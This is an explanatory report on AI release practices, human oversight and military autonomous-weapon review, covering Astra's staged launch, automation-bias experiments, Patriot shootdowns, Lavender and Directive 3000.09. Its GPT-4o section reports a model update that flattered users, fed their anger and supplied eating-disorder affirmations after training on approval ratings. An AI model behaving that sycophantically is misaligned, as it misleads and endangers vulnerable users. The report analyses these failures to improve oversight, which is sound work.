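OpenAI divided Astra's release by function. The company warned on 7 August that the model might be Critical, and the first customers got it 27 days later. Ordinary paying users were to follow within days, but with a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, according to Fortune (2026). A small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities. An earlier Fortune article (2026) reports that this group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI would admit more users once it was confident in the model's "calibration".

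A stage of a few days can reveal common problems. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at launch, and thousands of programmers would report that quickly. But a few days with selected organisations provide almost no evidence about a harm that occurs once in a million user-days. The limited launch also gave OpenAI time to add computing capacity for a very large model, so safety was not the only reason for it. Users complained about the staggered release, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

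Anthropic has kept its restrictions on dangerous functions for longer. In mid-November 2026, more than seven months after the first limited release, it still offered Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, while the public could use Fable models with safeguards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a staged process was an update to GPT-4o, and it involved no attacker. GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI said 500 million people used each week. The company began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, which the chatbot supplied.

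The fault came from training. OpenAI trains a model towards answers that score well on several signals, and it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which often reward agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had held flattery in check.

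The update had to pass four kinds of check. Results from offline tests of the model's skills and behaviour were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of OpenAI's launch tests specifically tracked flattery. In a small A/B test, which compares people who get the new version with people who keep the old one, users seemed to like the update.

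The remaining check was the judgement of experts who spent time talking to the model. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, although they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these concerns, but launched it after trial users responded well. It later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Users' approval had helped train the flattery into the model, and OpenAI then used their approval to judge the result, so adding more users would have made the wrong answer look more certain. The flattery was common enough that a small test could have revealed it if OpenAI had measured it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

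OpenAI handled the withdrawal fairly well. It watched the early signs for two days, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid new problems. The episode lasted about five days.

That is still a long time with so many users. Nobody knows how often the update seriously harmed people, but at a rate of one person per million user-days, the expected number would be about 360 if each weekly user was active one day a week, and 2,500 if they were all active every day.

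OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B test looked good. That shifts the burden of proof towards caution, though the company would still decide how much weight to give the impression.

### Learning from people who did not volunteer

OpenAI argues that no set of tests will catch everything. It says it tests extensively for extreme risks before launch, but that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems and learn what matters most to users. For example, its account of the GPT-4o update says the company had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, and that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for such advice. Laboratory testers would have struggled to discover this because they choose the questions themselves.

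But the ChatGPT users from whom OpenAI learned this lesson had not agreed to take part in a test, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, who know they are in one, hear about the risks and can leave. Users had no such choice about the April update because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. The company has since promised to announce such updates and explain their known limitations.

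The need to learn from real use justifies releasing a system only to as many people as it takes to reveal a fault, and only while someone is looking for one. OpenAI went from a small test to all its users in about a day, which left hardly any time to learn from the stages in between.

OpenAI's plan for an additional "alpha" phase, in which people choose to test some models before launch, would partly answer the objection about consent. But the volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts. Lonely people who confide in a chatbot may never join, so harms to them could stay hidden until general release. A developer could recruit a more varied group and pay them, as medical researchers often do, but it would have to protect distressed volunteers from the harms it was testing for.

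Users' consent also does not cover outsiders, such as patients in a hospital that a criminal attacks using the model. For these harms, the developer needs convincing evidence that its safeguards work before it gives access to anyone it has not vetted.

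## Human oversight and when it works

A staged rollout limits how many people a fault can reach, but someone still has to catch individual errors while the system runs. Laws and military policies usually give that job to a human overseer, who can do it only with:

- time to examine a decision before it takes effect
- information about the case that does not come only from the system
- competence to recognise a bad output, including the mistakes this system tends to make
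- authority to stop the system without needing permission or fearing punishment for a false alarm

If one of the requirements for human oversight is missing, the others may be of little use. Suppose software sets the doses on a hospital's infusion pumps while a nurse watches. She has time, training and a stop button, but if her screen shows the dose but not the patient's weight, she can't tell a safe dose from a fatal one.

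### In, on and out of the loop

The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's place in the process, but not whether the person can do the job. A third label, "out of the loop", applies if nobody can intervene between the system's decision and its effect.

| Condition | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | As long as the system waits, unless the workload sets the pace | The gap between noticing an error and its effect | None after the start |
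| Information | Often only what the system presents for approval | A long stream of normal readings | Only what people knew beforehand |
| Competence | Stays fresh if the person really judges each case | Fades, because the person seldom does the task | Matters only before the start |
| Authority | Nothing happens without approval | The person must act, and act in time | None after the start |

Having a human in the loop has a major advantage because the system does not act if the overseer fails to respond, whereas a system with a human on the loop carries on. But someone who has to approve 500 actions in a shift may be a weaker safeguard than someone who watches one slow machine.

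John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked for more than 35 years with Patriot, an air defence system with two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) concludes that people are very poor at monitoring a machine for hours and then intervening correctly. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice. Safety drivers in self-driving test cars face a similar monitoring problem.

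Leaving people out of the loop can still be the right choice. An airbag has to inflate within milliseconds, so people oversee it by testing it before anyone drives the car. Hawley accepts similar reasoning for a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators.

### Control or judgment

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, and many states, want "meaningful human control" over every use of force. US policy instead requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase has an agreed definition, but they can lead to different conclusions about what oversight a weapon needs.

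Suppose a commander launches a drone to spend four hours searching a wide area for enemy radars and destroying any it finds. The enemy jams radio signals, so nobody can call it back. The commander has studied the area, knows how the drone performed in tests and has good reason to think there are no civilians near the radars. The commander's judgment before the launch can be enough to satisfy the American phrase. It does not satisfy most versions of meaningful human control, because nobody knows which radar the drone will attack or can stop it if the enemy parks a radar truck beside a clinic in the third hour.

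The practical argument for the American position is that a weapon that needs a constant radio link is useless against an enemy who can jam it. The objection is that the commander's information goes out of date while the drone is still flying. Much less could change if the drone searched one small valley for ten minutes. Many supporters of meaningful human control would accept such limits as a form of control, so the disagreement is partly about how long the commander's judgment remains sound.

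A vague phrase may also have no effect. Patriot had to operate under "positive human control" for roughly 20 years, but Hawley reports that nobody clearly defined the term. Developers and commanders thought they had met the requirement even if there was little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

### Experiments on trust and checking

Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output, can make an overseer ineffective even when they have full authority. It produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

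In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found that people monitor machines badly when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts and beginners were both susceptible to complacency and bias. Simple practice did not cure the complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent the bias. Awareness alone may therefore achieve little, yet Article 14 of the EU's AI Act expects overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the output (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

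*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) is the largest experiment on military decisions. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, that was attributed to a human analyst or an AI, and most could change their answer. After advice attributed to an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Moderate knowledge and experience seem to produce more trust in AI than either very little or a lot.

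These figures measure reliance rather than error, though, because they count good and bad changes alike. The participants also had good reason to take advice, since they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, barely better than chance.

Professionals might behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people with some university education from the earlier sample, who took the same test. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

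Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. The paper counts 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 trials with AI advice expected from 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of advice per round.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the cadets' better results may not come from their training. The cadets were better at the task to begin with and took the test three years after the public did. But people can err by trusting a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

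Work on civilian tasks suggests that oversight depends a good deal on how much effort checking takes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), online workers reviewed emissions data that an AI had supposedly extracted, in which researchers had planted known errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 2,784 participants. The workers corrected fewer of the errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If an organisation lets reviewers approve an AI's output with one click but makes them fill in a form with six boxes to reject it, they will probably approve more errors.

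*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most of them began by trying to grade every test themselves. That is a sound way to find errors, but it uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. Anyone who promises both full human review and a large gain in speed should explain where the reviewers' time will come from.

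### Two Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had misclassified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the inquiry's findings, which can be compared with the four conditions.

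The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and, according to FlightGlobal, were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without warning its crew. The Patriot crew had completed their training, but it had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. They had the authority to hold fire, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

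After this accident, commanders wanted an extra check before each launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers switched to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. The new safeguard had no step between readying a launcher and firing it, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

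Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war, of which nine hit enemy missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of 18% per engagement, but the software may have misidentified a far smaller share of the objects it tracked. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same period, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would have produced about two false targets. When real threats are rare, even a very accurate system needs an overseer who expects some of its alarms to be wrong.

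The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, but recommended more control by operators. But when the Air Force tightened control after the F-18 shootdown, it barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, which often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

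### Twenty seconds per target

Lavender is an Israeli military system that marks people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, described the system and relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind each name in the early stages of the war. One source reported spending about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man.

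The Israeli military rejects this account and says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, The Conversation reports. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that checks lasted seconds is probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they attribute the use of Lavender to the levels of confidence that commanders accepted. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because neither a rule requiring independent examination nor one officer's habit shows how long officers generally spent on checks.

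The arithmetic is still useful, because any army that reviews machine-made lists faces it. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 checks take 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours, so one officer could finish them in a single shift. The errors that remain after review are:

Remaining error rate = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) relays +972's figure of a 10% error rate for Lavender, which would make 100 of 1,000 targets wrong. The shares caught in this table are invented:

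| Time per target | Hours for 1,000 targets | Share of errors caught | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 5% | 95 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 50% | 50 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 80% | 20 |

Checking only that the target is male would catch very few of the likely errors, because a man who shares a name with a Hamas member, or now has his old phone number, would pass. Careful review takes far longer, but 42 analysts could do 333 hours of work in one eight-hour day. Where a military can add enough staff, it can make fewer mistakes without slowing the war.

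Better software does not remove the need for good reviewers, and it may make reviewers worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose the software's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the reviewers relax and catch 10% of errors instead of 50%. The error rate after review still falls from 5% to 1.8%, but only because the software improved.

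The formula also leaves out the harm from strikes on correctly identified targets. Fortune (2024) reports +972's claim that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior member of Hamas. An officer with perfect information and an hour to review each target could still have followed that rule. Oversight catches departures from a rule, so it does not protect against a rule that is too permissive.

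### Testing the overseer

This evidence suggests that organisations should test whether oversight works before they depend on it, as they would with any other safeguard. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that can fail, for example through overwork or a badly placed approval step, and that therefore needs direct evaluation.

The most direct test is to plant errors, as the researchers did with the emissions data, and count how many the overseers catch. If they catch 40 of 50, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 67% to 89%. The overseers should not know which cases are planted, and they should work at their normal pace, since people who expect a test are likely to check more carefully. In a military system, a planted target must never be able to reach a weapon. The method measures only how well people catch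 the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

Hawley wants crews to practise on "tough cases" instead of drills, and to learn from experience when to trust the system. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its Patriot training, but in 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when crews met a situation they had not seen before.

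If overseers catch too few errors, an organisation can slow the system down, hire more reviewers or give them better information. It can also decide not to use the system for that task. That option is easy to forget once a rule makes human review the condition for going ahead.

### When an overseer makes matters worse

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He concluded that the policies therefore give a false sense of security and let software vendors and government agencies avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do.

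Promising human review could increase the number of errors if it leads an agency to adopt a less accurate system. Suppose an agency can choose between software that is wrong in 10% of cases and an older procedure that is wrong in 4%. It would normally reject the software, but accepts it because an official will review every output. If the official catches 30% of the errors, 7% of cases will still be wrong, leaving the public worse off than under the old procedure.

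The official may also take the blame. Some researchers call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F-18 case because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He traced the errors to decisions software engineers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. In 1992 he had written a paper warning of trouble if the Army kept using Patriot in automatic mode.

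Overseers do not always become scapegoats. Investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody was punished, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). There is also good reason to hold a named person accountable for a decision to use force. This becomes unfair when that person lacked the time, information or training to decide differently, and the people who could have provided them are not held accountable.

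Green would move the responsibility to institutions. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would take time, and a public review is hardly possible for secret weapons. But a legislature could ask an armed force in a closed session what share of planted errors its officers catch and how long they spend on each target.

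## Autonomous weapons and targeting: review before fielding

A supervisor in combat can do little about a fault in a weapon's design, so armed forces also review weapons before anyone uses them. The main American rule is the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It permits autonomous weapons, but a weapon that selects its own targets needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it is fielded, unless an exemption applies.

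### Which weapons need senior review

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. If an operator picks out four enemy tanks on a screen and fires a missile at them, the missile is *semi-autonomous*, even if it steers itself, because a person chose those tanks. If the operator sends a drone to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley, the drone is autonomous. An operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank does not count as one.

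| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at four tanks that an operator picked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that hunts for any tank of one model | Yes | The drone selects its targets |
| Gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship while an operator supervises | No | Supervised defence against equipment |
| The same gun with no way for the operator to intervene | Yes | Nobody supervises it |
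| Supervised gun that defends a base by firing at people | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment as a target |
| Automatic jammer that blinds a radar | No | Non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
| Software that attacks enemy computers by itself | No | The directive does not cover cyber weapons |

The exemption for supervised defence is meant for sudden or massed attacks, which leave no time to approve each shot. It probably covers systems like Patriot, because military usage counts an aircraft as equipment even with a pilot inside. Weapons of this type have a well-documented record of fatal mistakes, including the deaths of three American and British airmen killed by Patriot in 2003.

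Exempt weapons still have to pass tests and a legal review, and officials are supposed to record why the exemption applies. The directive does not cover cyber weapons. When the Pentagon updated it in 2023, the official in charge told DefenseScoop that other policies already governed them. At the time, AI models could not yet find and exploit unknown flaws by themselves, as GPT-6 Astra has since done.

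Most targeting software is also exempt from senior review. A weapon whose software finds, tracks and prioritises potential targets still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator decides which ones to engage. A program that only produces a list of names for an officer may not count as a weapon system, in which case the directive does not apply. The senior review therefore does not prevent an officer from approving a machine's suggestions after 20 seconds each.

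### Two approvals and what they require

Three officials must all agree to each approval. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, are two of the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

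Formal development generally begins once engineers have a preliminary design, so they can experiment before seeking the first approval. Fielding means putting a weapon to operational use by any route, including as a prototype, so a military service needs the second approval before using a drone in combat, even if it calls the drone an experiment.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
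|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations show that controls, training and procedures allow it |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Correction | No separate requirement | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
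| Law | Preliminary legal review | Final legal review |

Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions from an operator. Engineers must test changes made after the first operational tests to make sure those changes have not weakened critical safety features. A changed weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

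The directive requires officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but does not specify an acceptable error rate. It adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking anything. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so figures may exist elsewhere. Without such figures, two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same results and both be following the rules.

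A numerical threshold would also show how difficult the testing is. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that a drone attacks the wrong target less than once in 100 engagements, testers would need about 300 engagements without a mistake. That many live firings would be hard to pay for, so the directive encourages simulation. But simulations can miss errors involving things their designers didn't think to include, such as a clinic or a school bus.

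### The waiver and the missing record

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the senior approvals can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. As worded, the waiver covers those approvals and the checks that go with them. The general requirements for testing and legal review are in other sections of the directive and appear to still apply. A weapon fielded under a waiver would still need tests, but no senior official would have to confirm that the results were good enough.

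The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The weapon may already be in use by then. Still, this is more than the Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive requires for waivers of its bans.

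It is unclear how often the review has taken place or stopped a weapon. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had granted waivers, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The prospect of review may also have led developers to keep an operator in charge of selecting targets, which would be a kind of success.

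Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that a Pentagon official would not tell civil society groups whether any particular weapon had gone through the review. The organisation argued that the public cannot trust a policy without knowing how the Pentagon applies it. Legislators should know more because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon must report to Congress every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

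### What the January strategy changed

The public text of the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy did not drop the requirement for human judgment, though people disagree about this. The Department of War memorandum mentions neither human judgment nor Directive 3000.09, but omitting a directive does not repeal it. The White House also treated the directive as in force five months later, when it ordered an update. The strategy has a classified annex on special initiatives, but a secret repeal would be hard to reconcile with that order.

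The strategy could still weaken the review in practice. It created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The senior review is required only by the Pentagon's own policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive it. But the directive reserves the power to waive the review for the deputy secretary, and the strategy does not explain which rule prevails. If the board did waive a review, the Pentagon might argue that it did not have to notify Congress because the waiver was not made "under" the directive.

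The strategy also changes officials' incentives for approving weapons. Its leading projects report every month on how fast they deploy AI, and the Pentagon's AI office ranks a wider group by "speed and impact". One of the projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work that extends to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. There is no matching measure of mistaken attacks or near misses, so officials will probably feel more pressure from their superiors about speed than about errors.

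The strategy's requirement to adopt the newest AI models within 30 days of public release may also conflict with the directive. If an autonomous weapon relied on such a model, every replacement of the model would need new tests, and a large enough change in the weapon's behaviour would require another senior review. The strategy does not exempt weapons from the 30-day target, though a chatbot that drafts reports could meet it far more easily than a drone could.

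### The targeting doctrine and the case for speed

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how its forces choose what to attack, without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, and The Straits Times carried its report as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine's new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates each action (human in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (human on the loop). The chapter adds that fast warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

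The chapter is a forecast and does not approve any weapon. The same doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports a Pentagon official's response that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That promise is stricter than Directive 3000.09, but it isn't binding because it was only a statement to reporters.

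People who favour faster adoption argue, among other things, that some attacks leave too little time for a human to decide how to respond. An anti-ship missile that comes over the horizon 20 kilometres away will arrive in about 67 seconds at 300 metres a second, or about 22 seconds at 900 metres a second. Navies have used guns that can detect and shoot down such missiles automatically since about 1980, when the US Navy began fitting its ships with the Phalanx system. These four decades of use show that armed forces can accept weapons that fire automatically.

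That experience supports the exemption for supervised defence better than it supports fielding other autonomous weapons. A ship's gun guards a small area of sea and sky, where few harmless objects fly straight at the ship at the speed of a missile, but a drone searching a town for armed trucks will encounter many harmless ones. Even in air defence, Patriot has mistakenly shot down friendly aircraft that shared the sky with real threats.

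Jammed radio links, which supporters also cite as making autonomy necessary, are a reason for full autonomy only when nobody can pick the target in advance. In many cases the operator can select the target before the link fails. The directive then classes a drone that steers itself for the last kilometre as semi-autonomous and requires no senior review.

Some argue that AI could spare civilians by making targeting more precise. Shortly before the doctrine changed, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a primary school next to a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI might help prevent such errors, for example by checking each proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine. This is a good argument for software that can stop a strike but a weaker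 one for software that can start one, because a false alarm from a checking program usually means a delay, while a false alarm from a weapon can kill someone.

None of these arguments directly shows that the review should be shorter. A gun that must react within a second can still be tested for a year. The better argument for quick approval is that enemies change their tactics, so a weapon that passed its tests in spring may be useless by autumn. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the Pentagon's work on a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the armed forces buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They also promised not to declare new systems "ready on paper".

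Combat provides evidence that no test range can. But it is much better at showing whether a weapon hit the enemy than whether it hit somebody else, since the victims of a mistaken strike are often behind enemy lines and may go uncounted. Using a weapon in combat also counts as fielding it, so the directive requires the senior officials to approve it beforehand.

The directive could cause serious problems in a war where the enemy changes its jamming every month, because a substantial change in countermeasures can trigger a new senior review. Reviewers could avoid many of these problems by approving a range of changes at the start. For instance, they might let engineers update a drone's jamming resistance after a short set of tests, but require another review before the drone attacks a new class of target. The existing text seems to allow this, since it requires a new review only for changes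 outside the scope of the earlier approval.

### An update due by 3 September

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. According to a summary in the Small Wars Journal, one purpose was to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command and operational authorities.

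The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version of the directive remains the latest public text. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so some legislators could learn of a new version before the public does.

A delay might be a good sign if officials are using it to resolve difficult questions, such as whether targeting software should count as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that it should, because the software that combines sensor data and selects targets now matters as much as the drone that delivers the explosive. That definition would close the gap for systems that propose targets to an officer. It could also cover every database that feeds a target list, unless it were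 limited to software that ranks or selects targets.

The 2023 directive calls for "rigorous" tests of weapons that use AI but has no specific protocols for testing the technology, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. An update that set a maximum error rate for each class of weapon would make the review stricter, even if it also sped the review up.

### Counting delay as a risk

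On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of weapons and sensors that protect American forces from drones. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum in November.

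The memorandum tells officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the department's announcement, which includes these changes:

- Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days after the lawyers have the information they need.
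- A service may not repeat another's weapons safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials should give interim or conditional approval if tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.
- An official who refuses a request must explain why in writing and send the explanation to the task force.
- If an official has not acted within 30 days, the person who made the request notifies the secretary's office.

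Several of these are sensible. A second safety review of an unchanged system rarely finds much, and a conditional approval can work like an early stage of a rollout if someone checks the results before it becomes permanent. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the department will not treat buying a system as a success until operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely. The memorandum does not change the rules on when troops may use counter-drone systems.

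Delay can be a risk when drones are attacking a base. Suppose a defensive system would save half a life a month on average, and two more months of tests have a 5% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill 10 people. On average, waiting would lose one life and save half of one, so the base should have the system now. But suppose the base is next to an airport, and the same fault would bring down an airliner, killing 100 people. The tests would then save five lives on average, so the base should wait. The memorandum is right that officials should consider both risks, but they need estimates of both to do so.

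Its procedures favour approval, though. A refusal requires a signed explanation that goes to a task force whose purpose is to field these systems, and the announcement contains no equivalent rule for approvals. An official who has doubts but little evidence may therefore find it easier to say yes, which is the opposite of how a conservative threshold works. Supervised weapons that protect a base from drones are also generally exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09, so the safety and legal reviews that the memorandum shortens are a large part of the scrutiny they get.

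### Whether the reviewers have enough people

A review also depends on the people who carry it out. The October survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Pentagon AI projects follow the responsible-AI tenets unevenly. Six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment, according to KJZZ. A review is supposed to find risks, so the four who did not report any may deserve more questions than the six who did, although some of the projects were at an early stage.

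The tenets are weaker than the directive because they come from a memo, not a binding department instruction, according to Alissa Czyz, who led the GAO's work. But the directive refers to the same body of policy. It requires the senior officials to verify that an autonomous weapon that uses AI is consistent with the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI before they approve it. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts (45%) were still incomplete in April. The officials may therefore be checking weapons against a plan whose guidance and tools are only partly ready.

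The working council that coordinates this policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told the GAO that more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during those months. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it should meet, so it could easily stop again.

The Responsible AI Division has three staff, each with about 100 AI projects, and officials did not expect to fill its seven vacant posts during a reorganisation. The division mainly provides guidance and does not approve weapons, but projects that get no guidance are more likely to reach the reviewers with problems that could have been fixed earlier.

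Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that the Pentagon should treat responsible AI and effective AI as the same thing. This is a useful reply to the claim that review only slows an army down, because a targeting program that mistakes a barn for a command post wastes a missile and leaves the real command post working.

### The Senate's draft and its status

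In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft 2027 defence bill that would require the review by law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Republican majority accepted language that largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, so basic rules on autonomous weapons seem to have support from both parties, at least in the committee.

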